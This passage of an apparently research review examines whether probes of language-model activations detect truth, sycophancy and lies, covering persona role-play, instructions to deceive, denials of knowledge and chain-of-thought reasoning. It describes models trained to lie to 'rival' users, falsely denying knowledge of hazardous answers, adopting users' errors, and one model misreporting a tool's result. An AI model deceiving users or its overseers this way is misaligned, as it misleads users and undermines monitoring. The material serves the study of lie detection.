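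For the override account to hold, something must also outweigh the signal. In Qwen2.5-72B, Pandey removed the MLPs of 16 layers one at a time. Removing the layer 70 MLP moved the answer 1.72 logits away from agreement, so that MLP normally promotes agreement. Removing the layer 78 MLP moved the answer 4.70 logits towards agreement. A wish for the user's approval seems unlikely to be what promotes agreement, at least in the models Shapira and colleagues tested. Four commercial models followed a user's false claim about equally often whether they were told that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would.

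A model that agrees with a wrong user may have registered the error but agreed because something else outweighed it, or it may not have registered the error at all. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to start with facts the model has demonstrably learned and sort its replies to wrong users by whether it agreed. They could train an error probe on isolated statements, then compare its scores when the model agreed with a wrong user and when it agreed with a correct one. The reply is "yes" in both cases, so a difference in scores could not come from the reply itself. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* uses similar pairs, with the same pressure and the same reply to a true and a false claim, but the researchers wrote the replies, so the model did not generate the agreement itself.

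If the model registered the error but something else outweighed it, runs with a wrong user should score well above runs with a correct one, and perhaps as high as runs where the model disagreed. Averaging out the signal in the wrong-user runs should then make the model's "yes" even more probable, which would show that the signal had been making agreement less likely. If runs with wrong and correct users score alike, the probe provides no evidence that the model registered the error in those runs, even if the same heads detect similar errors when it disagrees.

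## What truth probes measure and where they stop working

A researcher could train a probe on isolated true and false statements, then apply it to a model's replies under pressure to test whether the model represents a claim as false while agreeing with it. This works only if the probe measures the same thing in both settings, and often it does not. Some probes that classify ordinary facts well do little better than chance on sycophantic answers, and others consistently rank falsehoods above truths when a model has a reason to lie.

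### From factual statements to sycophantic answers

Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind also worked well on the other four.

To test sycophancy, they asked the model science and mathematics questions neutrally, then asked again with a biography in which the user claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and stated an answer. They counted the reply as a sycophantic lie if the model dropped its original answer for the user's. They matched each lie with a case that had the same biography and question, but in which the user preferred a different answer and the model kept its original one. The probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of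 only about 0.55 on these replies. A probe trained on the sycophantic replies scored above 0.95, and a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one.

A model can have a general truth direction even if a probe trained on one kind of statement fails on another. Suppose an activation vector has two entries. In factual statements, the entries are +1 and +3 when the statement is true and −1 and −3 when it is false, so a probe trained on them relies mostly on the second entry. In sycophantic replies, the first entry still tracks truth, but the second varies for unrelated reasons, so the probe does little better than chance. A direction that used only the first entry would separate true from false in both settings, and training on both kinds of data would find it.

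But a jointly trained probe can also succeed when the two settings have no signal in common. Suppose truth changes only the first entry of the activation vector for factual statements, while sycophantic and honest replies differ only in the second entry. A probe that adds the two entries would then work in both settings.

Ying and colleagues could predict which probes would transfer by comparing their directions. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in transfer. A cosine weighted by the covariance Σ of the test vectors explained 98%:

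cos_Σ(*w*₁, *w*₂) = *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ / √(*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁ · *w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂).

Weighting the cosine discounts differences between probes that cannot change how they rank statements. For example, the probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92. If the test vectors vary only in their first entry, both probes rank the statements identically, and their weighted cosine is 1. This matters because the model's vectors have 8,192 entries but vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions.

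The steering results for Llama-3.1-8B fit the view that the general direction combines narrower ones. Steering with the general direction lowered the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 7%, and steering with the sycophancy-specific direction lowered it further. A general direction that contained a sycophancy component would therefore do worse on factual questions than a purely factual one. All the effects were small, and they nearly disappeared on questions where the model initially favoured the wrong answer.

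The probe may also have scored 0.55 because the model had come to treat the user's answer as true. Ying and colleagues call the changed answers lies because they differ from the neutral ones, but a user's doctorate is some evidence that the user is right. If the model had been persuaded, even a perfect truth probe would score the changed and unchanged answers alike, and its AUROC would be about 0.5. The jointly trained probe's success does not rule this out, because that probe could detect the switch to the user's answer without detecting whether the answer was true.

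Post-training widens the gap between sycophantic lies and the other kinds of truth. Probes trained on those other kinds scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the post-trained versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this gap may help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether it causes sycophancy.

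Pandey found that a probe transferred much better in the opposite direction, from users' claims to isolated statements, and that training against sycophancy barely changed this. But Pandey's probe had to detect a false claim in the user's prompt, whereas Ying and colleagues' probes had to detect that the model's own reply departed from its earlier answer. A model could represent that a user's claim is false without representing that its own reply has changed.

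### Agreement with true and false claims

When a model agrees with a user, its reply may look the same whether the user is right or wrong. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared the model's vectors in these two cases. Users stated simple facts or sums, such as "I believe 18 − 12 = 5", and the dataset included only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. The researchers computed one difference-of-means direction for agreement with false claims and another for agreement with true ones, contrasting each with all other replies.

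In layers 2 to 10, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, and in the middle layers of Qwen3-30B the two kinds of agreement could be told apart with an AUROC above 0.97. The early layers therefore seem to distinguish agreement from disagreement, and later layers also distinguish the two kinds of agreement. The direction for flattery ("You are brilliant") was nearly at right angles to both agreement directions.

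Steering could also change sycophantic and genuine agreement separately. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement to Qwen3-30B changed the rate of agreement with false claims by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the most affected of the other behaviours changed by 1.0. Buchan's intervention, however, also reduced agreement with correct statements. This may be because Buchan contrasted agreement with disagreement, while Vennemeyer and colleagues contrasted sycophantic agreement with replies that included genuine agreement.

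These results show that a model can represent a claim as false while processing a reply that agrees with the claim, but not that it does so when it agrees without intervention. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with almost none of the false claims in this dataset, so it is very unlikely to have generated the sycophantic replies used to compute the direction. A model given a prewritten reply containing "18 − 12 = 5" may detect an error that it would never have made itself.

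Vennemeyer and colleagues also tried steering on questions about common misconceptions, where the unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies. The effect on sycophantic agreement was 4.5 times the largest side effect. This test of the steering is more realistic, but it doesn't show whether the unsteered model had registered the errors it agreed with.

### Truth and the prescribed answer

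A probe can also confuse the truth with the answer the model is supposed to give. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to judge statements truthfully, neutrally or incorrectly, and to reply only "True" or "False". On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 97% under the neutral prompt to 10% under the deceptive one. Mistral 7B mostly disobeyed the deceptive prompt and still answered correctly 92% of the time.

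Linear probes could predict the output of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B from their middle layers under all three instructions. Long and colleagues infer that the models preserve the factual signal and reverse the answer in later layers. However, each instruction had its own probe, trained to predict the model's output rather than the truth. If a model usually answers "False" to true statements, a probe can predict its output by detecting the truth and reversing it. High accuracy therefore shows that the vectors encode the truth, the model's output or both, but not which.

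Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. In Llama, the average features under the truthful and deceptive instructions diverged most sharply at about layers 10 to 15, while those under the truthful and neutral instructions stayed close. But each average covered both true and false statements. If the deceptive instruction only reversed the truth signal, true and false statements would move in opposite directions, and these movements would cancel out in the average over a balanced dataset. The measured shift therefore more likely reflects the instruction itself than a reversal of the truth signal.

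Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, designed a game in which the prescribed answer is sometimes false. The system prompt gives the value of an access flag, either 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The model answers in a code that changes on every trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so no letter always stands for the same value.

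| | Flag is 1, ally asks | Flag is 1, rival asks | Flag is 0, ally asks | Flag is 0, rival asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Letter under the example code | K | L | L | K |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on the ally trials, where the model is honest. The first two rows are identical in those columns, so training is the same whether the label is the true value or the prescribed answer. The data therefore don't determine which of the two the probe will track on rival trials, where they are opposites.

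Swapping the labels reverses every comparison that an AUROC counts, so the same probe's two scores on rival trials must satisfy

AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth).

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and the trained model lied on every rival trial. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value on rival trials, which makes it an almost perfect detector of the prescribed answer (0.994). A probe trained on both kinds of trial recovered the true value from the same vectors with an AUROC of 1.000. The truth was clearly still decodable, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the training taught the model to hide or erase it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so its better score may not be due entirely to separating the labels.

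In the models where the ally-trained probe inverted, it ranked rival trials correctly at earlier layers and inverted at layers closer to the output. The choice of layer can therefore determine whether such a probe appears to detect truth or its opposite.

Ying and colleagues also combined true and false statements with the instruction to "pretend you're a dishonest person", and counted the *true* statements as lies because they broke the instruction. With these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked whether statements followed the instruction would score near 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements again scored about 0.55, so they did not reliably track either.

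A probe that classifies honest cases perfectly can still fail when the model deceives. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and tested two probes on each. The first was trained on ally trials, the honest cases, under that wording, and the second on ally trials under a reference wording. For one of the instructions, both probes classified new ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the first probe's AUROC for the true value was 0.080 and the second's was 0.986. A researcher who retrained the probe for each prompt could mistake this difference between probes for a change in the model.

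The prompt states the flag's value, so the probe trained on both kinds of trial may simply read a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on ally and rival trials was at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against copying. However, none of the models Jayabahu tested on this version deceived rivals reliably.

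The probe that best measured truth changed the model's answers only weakly when used for steering. Jayabahu steered a model instructed to deceive rivals, on trials where the flag was 1. Steering at layer 32 along the direction trained on ally trials moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%, while the direction trained on both ally and rival trials moved it only between 37% and 52%.

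### Probes under false-believing personas

Role-play tests whether a probe measures the model's usual answers or those of the character it is playing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave three models 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They collected 8,916 replies in which the models either answered factually as the usual assistant or contradicted the facts in character. They kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly in all five sampled replies, and counted any contradiction of those answers as a lie, even if it fit the persona's beliefs.

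They then tested eight probes from earlier research. In the first test, each true reply followed the ordinary assistant prompt and each false one followed a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the prompt. In the second test, both replies followed the same persona prompt. The researchers also built three datasets to check for confounds, properties that usually accompany truth and that a probe may detect instead:

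- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt says that the persona privately believes something false, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", but does not tell the model to say so.
- **Compliance.** The model must give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct reply, "(13)", breaks this rule and the incorrect one, "[11]", follows it.

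The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes in Llama 3.3 70B. The follow-up probe comes from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), where it loses much of its accuracy on lies trained into a model.

| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
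| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
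| New probe, with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Two probes that had done well in the first test scored below chance under a shared persona prompt. Results were worse on the compliance test, where a probe that scored 0.032 ranked the incorrect but properly formatted reply above the correct one in about 97% of comparisons. Only one of the earlier probes, built from the single question "Are you being deceptive?", passed the compliance test, but it scored 0.000 on persona belief.

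A probe that can't distinguish truth from compliance would be a particular problem for studying sycophancy. If a model represents agreement with the user as doing what the user wants, the probe could score a sycophantic falsehood as honest. Von Klinski and colleagues did not test this case.

Their new probe uses the same kind of remedy as Jayabahu's. Its training data include ordinary statements, negated ones and questions for which the prompt demands the wrong answer, so truth no longer coincides with compliance or likelihood. Its perfect scores on those two tests are therefore unsurprising. Its 0.976 under a shared persona prompt is more informative because its training data contained no such personas. This suggests that a probe can still distinguish a fact from the persona's falsehood while the persona is active. However, the researchers copied the true replies from the ordinary assistant,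 so the model had not produced them in character.

The three confounds also do not explain every failure. In Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe scored almost perfectly on all three confound tests, but scored 0.171 when both replies followed the same persona prompt. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that models represent the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas. This may be another reason for such failures, since a direction learned from the usual assistant may fit other characters poorly.

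### Whether a persona's answers depend on the truth directions

If a truth probe scores a persona's false claim as true, the persona may have changed what the model treats as true. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) tested whether that change produces the false answers. Models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families played a European scholar living in 1500. They labelled as true 41% to 89% of the falsehoods believed at that time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings also moved towards "true".

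When Ghosh removed the truth directions from the models' vectors, the persona's effect shrank by 0% to 13%. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. This probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. The persona therefore changes both the probe readings and the answers, but its effect on the answers mostly doesn't come through the directions the probes measure.

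This weakens the case for treating such a reading as evidence of a changed belief. The reading shifts as it would if the belief had changed, but the false answer mostly persists without that shift. The result does not rule out a changed belief, because Ghosh tested only linear probes and the model could represent truth in a nonlinear form or in other directions. Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect of the persona.

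Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used a stricter comparison between two groups of statements on the same topics. Both groups are false today, but the historical persona would have believed only one of them. If a probe's reading rises for both groups, the persona has made the model score falsehoods in general as true. If it rises only for the statements the persona would have believed, the probe is following the persona's beliefs. Prompting a model to play the persona and ordinary fine-tuning both changed what the model said but had little effect on its representation of truth. Training that causes emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly, produced a large shift in that representation.

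Ghosh reports a clearer effect of prompting on the probes than Sturgeon and colleagues do. The choice of statements may explain part of the difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues compare two groups of falsehoods. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that Sturgeon and colleagues also placed the statements in the user's turn, so those results may show how a model in character represents a claim it reads, rather than one it makes. But both studies suggest that a prompted persona can produce falsehoods with little contribution from the truth directions that researchers have found.

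### Lies about knowledge

A model can also lie by saying "I do not know the answer" when it does know. Whether this statement is false depends on what the model knows rather than on the outside world, so a probe trained on facts about cities or chemistry may not detect the lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studies such denials using Liars' Bench, a collection of lies produced by language models. In one of its datasets, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions even though they have been shown to know them.

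They compared two kinds of direction. A *persona direction* is the difference between a model's average vectors when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. To find a *knowledge direction*, they used 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private details of real places. They inserted the same denials after both sets of questions and subtracted one set's average vector from the other's, so the wording of the reply could not account for the difference.

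The persona directions mostly tracked the words of the reply. Almost all the lies in the dataset were denials of knowledge, so flagging every denial as a lie gives an AUROC of 0.916 for Llama-3.3-70B without using the model's activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore isolated the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." In Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. On these replies, the three main persona directions did no better than random directions in Llama and Qwen and reached the edge of the random range in Gemma. In Mistral, one of the three did better than random directions.

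The knowledge direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of the four models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. Differences between the questions may have contributed to its success, because a classifier given only their text could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time, and 86% of the time in a more closely matched set. The directions would also make unreliable monitors. When Al Zami and colleagues set cut-offs that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they evaluated caught even half of the lies.

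For the Helium question, this approach would test whether the pressured run still contains a signal that the model can answer the question, rather than whether "Hydrogen" looks false. Such a signal would be evidence that the model still has the knowledge, but it would not show that the model had compared that knowledge with its reply.

Neither approach covers every way of misleading someone. Berger (2026) points out in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that a model can deceive without stating anything false, and that some models do so reliably. A probe that looks for false statements may miss this kind of deception.

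### The objections of Levinstein and Herrmann

Many of these problems appear in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, an early critique by the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023). They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers for LLaMA 30B. Trained on other topics, the classifiers judged scientific statements with 81% to 83% accuracy. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. The classifiers often gave a statement and its negation the same verdict.

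Levinstein and Herrmann added the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53% and 60%. They conclude that the original classifiers had probably learned something that only correlated with truth in their training data. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, their shorter account of the work, also reports that the label-free method of Burns and colleagues achieved only 50% to 57% accuracy on pairs of statements and their negations.

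Later researchers largely answered the objection about negation. As Jayabahu explains, Bürger and colleagues (2024) found that a probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes a general truth direction with one that depends on whether the statement is negated. Training on both affirmative and negated statements separates the two directions. Only about 3% of Levinstein and Herrmann's training data consisted of negated statements, so the general direction may have existed even though their classifiers didn't find it.

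Their second objection concerns the labels. Researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth they can establish, and in such statements truth coincides with many other properties, such as being commonly believed, easy to verify online, socially acceptable to assert, or believed by a particular person. A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would pass the usual tests.

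Later studies have shown how to rule out particular alternatives, but they have also confirmed that the concern was justified. Marks and Tegmark separated truth from likelihood. Von Klinski and colleagues separated it from a persona's belief and from compliance, alternatives that Levinstein and Herrmann had not listed. Each new dataset eliminates only the alternatives its designers thought of. Common belief is especially hard to exclude, because this requires statements that most people get wrong and the model demonstrably gets right.

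Levinstein and Herrmann also object to treating a probe's probability as the model's own confidence. The training penalty on these probabilities applies to the probe, not to the language model. The problem is especially clear in the method of Burns and colleagues, because its penalty favours extreme probabilities even if the model is unsure.

Most of the later studies avoid this difficulty without solving it. They report AUROCs, which depend only on how a probe ranks statements. A probe could rank every true statement above every false one without showing whether the model was 60% or 99% sure. This matters for sycophancy because a user's opinion more easily changes an answer the model was less sure of.

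## What happens when the model reasons in text before answering

When a model has to answer with a single letter, researchers can look for the answer at one position, the last token of the prompt. Many current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Each token in that text becomes input for the tokens that follow, so a model can retrieve a fact, write it down and use it a hundred tokens later.

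Reasoning in text before answering gives a false answer more ways to form. On the Helium question, a model could favour Helium at the end of the prompt, write a bad argument for Hydrogen, and then answer Hydrogen because the argument in its context now supports it. A lens would show Helium before the reasoning and Hydrogen just before the answer, but neither reading would show how the answer changed. Researchers therefore have to track which answer the model favours through the text as well as through the layers.

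### Reruns from each sentence

Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the sentences where a model commits to a user's error. They tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on science exam questions, and kept only questions that a model answered correctly in at least six of ten neutral attempts. Because a bare "I think it's X" rarely misled these models, they put the wrong suggestion at the end of a five-turn conversation in which the user had described a personal worry or loss.

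To measure a sentence's effect, the researchers cut the reasoning off just before it and let the model finish 20 times. They then did the same with the sentence included. The importance of sentence *k* is

Imp(*s*ₖ) = acc(*s*₁…*s*ₖ₋₁) − acc(*s*₁…*s*ₖ),

where acc is the share of completions that end in the correct answer. If 16 of 20 completions are correct without the sentence and 4 of 20 are correct with it, its importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A sentence counts as a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5, and as a correct-reasoning anchor if it is −0.5 or lower. The method took more than 200,000 completions for 509 conversations, of which 101 had ended in the user's wrong answer.

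In one conversation, a tsunami had destroyed the user's grandmother's village, and the user suggested that tidal waves and sedimentation are the most common events at tectonic plate boundaries. The model at first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but its fifth sentence mentioned the village and included the words "leaning towards tidal waves and sedimentation". The researchers measured the probability of each option after every sentence. At the fifth sentence, the log ratio between the correct answer and the suggested one fell from 5.4 to −2.4, so the correct answer went from about 220 times as probable as the suggested one to about one eleventh as probable.

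The model often recovers after a sycophantic anchor, despite what the name suggests. In the tsunami example, the model conceded in the next sentence that earthquakes and volcanoes are "definitely related", and the log ratio rose by 2.4, back to zero. The 509 conversations contained 1,462 sycophantic anchors, or nearly three per conversation, yet four fifths of the conversations ended correctly. The share of correct completions must recover between anchors, since it could not otherwise fall by half three times.

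### Whether the prompt settles the answer

The researchers also trained linear probes on the vector at the end of each sentence. The table gives the probes' balanced accuracy (chance is 50%). The last two columns compare a probe at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, with one at the end of a sycophantic anchor.

| Model | Sycophantic or correct anchor | Sycophantic anchor or neutral sentence | Correct anchor or neutral sentence | End of prompt | End of anchor |
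|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84.6% | 77.5% | 64.0% | 55.1% | 72.9% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 79.3% | 75.5% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 78.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.1% | 73.2% | 70.1% | 63.2% | 74.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 73.8% | 76.9% | 70.6% | 68.3% | 76.8% |

Accuracy rose between the two positions in every model. It also rose over the 30 tokens leading up to the end of the anchor, rising five to eight times as fast in the last five tokens as in the first five. Duszenko and colleagues conclude that sycophancy builds gradually during the reasoning and that the prompt does not determine it.

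The figures support a weaker conclusion. At the end of the prompt, only the Llama model's probe was close to chance. In the other three models, the probe at that point already had more than half of the later probe's advantage over chance.

Even if a probe did no better than chance, that would not show that the prompt had little influence. The researchers sampled the models' tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt could lead to different answers. Suppose a prompt gives a model a 50% probability of agreeing. The vectors at the end of the prompt might encode that probability exactly, but no probe could use them to predict better than chance whether the model will agree in a particular run.

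Other researchers have found stronger signals before the reasoning starts. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied motivated reasoning, in which a model shifts to an answer hinted at in the prompt and justifies it without mentioning the hint. Across several model families, probes could predict motivated reasoning before the model had written any of its reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, conclude that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before they reason. Models trained to reason at length, like those in the anchors study, may determine their answer later.

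### Suppressed knowledge or a different kind of sentence

In all four models, the probes were better at telling neutral sentences from sycophantic anchors than from correct-reasoning anchors. The gap was 13.5 percentage points in the Llama model and between 3 and 6.3 points in the others. Duszenko and colleagues suggest that a model must suppress its knowledge of the correct answer to agree with the user, and that this suppression leaves a trace. They propose testing this hypothesis by checking whether the gap is larger when the model is more confident in the correct answer.

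The gap could also arise because the two types of anchor sentence differ in wording and position. An earlier version of the paper, Duszenko's *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), reports that the word "user" appears ten times as often in sycophantic anchors, while correct-reasoning anchors contain more scientific vocabulary. Sycophantic anchors also cluster in the first 5% to 15% of the reasoning, whereas correct-reasoning anchors are spread more evenly. A probe could therefore detect that the model is writing about the user, or that the reasoning has just begun, without detecting any suppressed knowledge. The probes also had about four times as many sycophantic anchors as correct-reasoning anchors to learn from (1,462 compared with 360).

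Duszenko compared the probes with a classifier that saw only the words, using a lower importance threshold of 0.2. The probe did better in the Llama model, at 91.9% compared with 76.7%. The two were nearly equal in the Qwen models, and the classifier did better in Falcon, at 75.9% compared with 67.2%. Falcon combines attention with another way of carrying information forward, and Duszenko suggests that the missing signal is stored there, where the probes could not read it. The probe's advantage in the Llama model does not necessarily come from suppression, since the vector at the end of a sentence also carries information from everything before it, including the user's suggestion.

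A more direct test would track the signal for the correct answer. If the model suppresses that answer, the signal should be strong before the anchor and weaken at the anchor, and blocking the components that weaken it should restore the correct answer.

### Preference across tenths of the reasoning

Reasoning can also keep a model from adopting a user's error. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models suggested answers, attributed either to the user or to "a Stanford professor", and compared the models' direct answers with their answers after step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often each model adopted a wrong suggestion on factual questions that it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

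| Model | User, direct answer | User, with reasoning | Professor, direct answer | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |

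Reasoning reduced sycophancy in five of the six models but increased it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the reduction may reflect new mistakes. Llama chose an option that was neither its neutral answer nor the suggested one 31% to 37% of the time with reasoning, and 4% to 5% without it. Such a choice is wrong whenever the neutral answer was correct.

For the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, Feng and colleagues then followed the preference through the reasoning. They divided each chain of thought into ten parts of equal length. After each part, they added "Therefore, the best answer is (" and used the tuned lens to compute

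Δ*L* = logit(neutral answer) − logit(suggested answer).

At the last layer, a positive value means that the model would prefer its neutral answer to the suggested one if the reasoning stopped there. They sorted the runs by the model's answers with and without reasoning:

- **Persistent sycophancy.** The model adopted the suggestion both times, and its preference for the suggestion grew as it reasoned.
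- **Corrected by reasoning.** The model adopted the suggestion only when it answered directly. With reasoning, its preference moved from the suggestion to its neutral answer.
- **Induced by reasoning.** The model adopted the suggestion only after reasoning, and its preference moved from its neutral answer to the suggestion.
- **Consistently unbiased.** The model adopted the suggestion neither time, and its preference was stable.

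Feng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning and is not fixed by the input. But they sorted cases by the model's direct answer and its final answer, which largely determines where each curve begins and ends. An answer forced before any reasoning should resemble the direct answer, and the last reading should match the final answer.

The new information is how the values change between the start and end of the reasoning, but averaging across runs can misrepresent that change. Suppose ten runs each jump from +5 to −5 at a single point, with one jump in each tenth of the reasoning. The average then falls by 1 in each tenth, although no run changed gradually. The smooth curves could therefore come from abrupt changes like the one in the tsunami example.

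The group sizes are better evidence than the curves that reasoning can change the answer in either direction. On factual questions with a suggestion from the user, reasoning corrected 332 of Qwen's answers and induced sycophancy in 26. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it corrected 49 and induced sycophancy in 159. The curves do not always show movement toward or away from the truth, because they also include moral dilemmas and attitude surveys, and the neutral answer to a factual question was sometimes wrong.

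### In what sense reasoning hides sycophancy

Feng and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify chains of reasoning that ended in a sycophantic answer. On factual questions, the most common pattern was inconsistency, in which the reasoning supported a different answer, or none, but the model still chose the suggested option. Other chains contained calculation errors, invented facts or overlooked conditions. On questions of opinion, the reasoning usually gave only the advantages of the suggested choice.

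Some researchers describe reasoning that supports a suggested wrong answer as deceptive and say that it masks sycophancy. A false fact or a calculation error can make a wrong answer look well supported, but readers can easily see an abrupt change in the conclusion. Models also make calculation errors when nobody has suggested an answer. To find out how many errors the suggestion caused, researchers would have to compare them with the errors behind wrong answers to neutral prompts.

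Reasoning text may also hide sycophancy by leaving out the suggestion. But the text usually left it out even when reasoning corrected the answer, so the omission doesn't reliably indicate concealment. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that any written account of a model's computation has to be selective, and that omitting a hint does not by itself make the account unfaithful. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* distinguishes hints from intermediate results. A model may write that the hexadecimal number 66666 is 419,430 in decimal because later steps need that value, but mentioning a hint doesn't produce a value that later steps need. On this view, a hint could nudge the reasoning steps without the model hiding anything.

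### Frontier models that compute one answer and write another

Anthropic has looked for the internal causes of such mismatches in Claude. Its 2025 circuit-tracing work includes a mathematics problem in which the model works backwards from a user's hint. According to a reader's comment on the accompanying post, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Claude starts from the number the calculation should end at, then finds steps that lead there. Suppose the last step multiplies a hard-to-compute value by 5, and the user has suggested that the answer is 4. A model working backwards would write 0.8 for the hard value, because 0.8 × 5 = 4. It could do this without ever representing the correct value.

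Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case from training in which the model solved −½*S* = −12 and repeatedly found that *S* = 24, but kept writing 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident" and finally answered 48. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and often saw it on problems where training had mistakenly rewarded a wrong answer, as it had rewarded 48 here.

To find the cause, Anthropic used an attribution graph, which traces how internal features contribute to an output. The graph linked the written "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. Anthropic had also trained a copy of the model to describe internal vectors in words, and this copy gave "the standard answer is 48" for a token in the problem statement. Both results suggest that the model had memorised 48 and that this memory competed with its calculation.

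Anthropic saw the same behaviour in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in about 0.01% of training transcripts. Wrong labels did not explain every case, because the model also got stuck on variable names in code. The cause may be memorised sequences in general. The model usually recovered, but sometimes gave up and returned something like an empty list.

In another test of Opus 4.6, a tool returned 492 for a problem whose correct answer was 491. The model incorrectly told the user that the tool had returned 491. According to the attribution graph, the model had computed 491 while reading the question, and this earlier result influenced its reply more than the tool's output did. Anthropic found no sign that the model gave this number in order to deceive.

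Features related to deception and mistakes became active on the tokens after "491". Anthropic infers that the model recognised the discrepancy after writing the number. A lie-detection probe that reads only the end of a reply could pick up this later signal, and a researcher might mistake it for knowledge the model had when it produced the false statement.

No user pressed for a wrong answer in either case. Opus 4.6 scored near zero on Anthropic's sycophancy prompts, even when researchers weakened its internal representations of being tested. The two cases show that a frontier model can compute one answer and state another, but they are not evidence that it does so to please users.

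### Answers set aside and answers reasoned into

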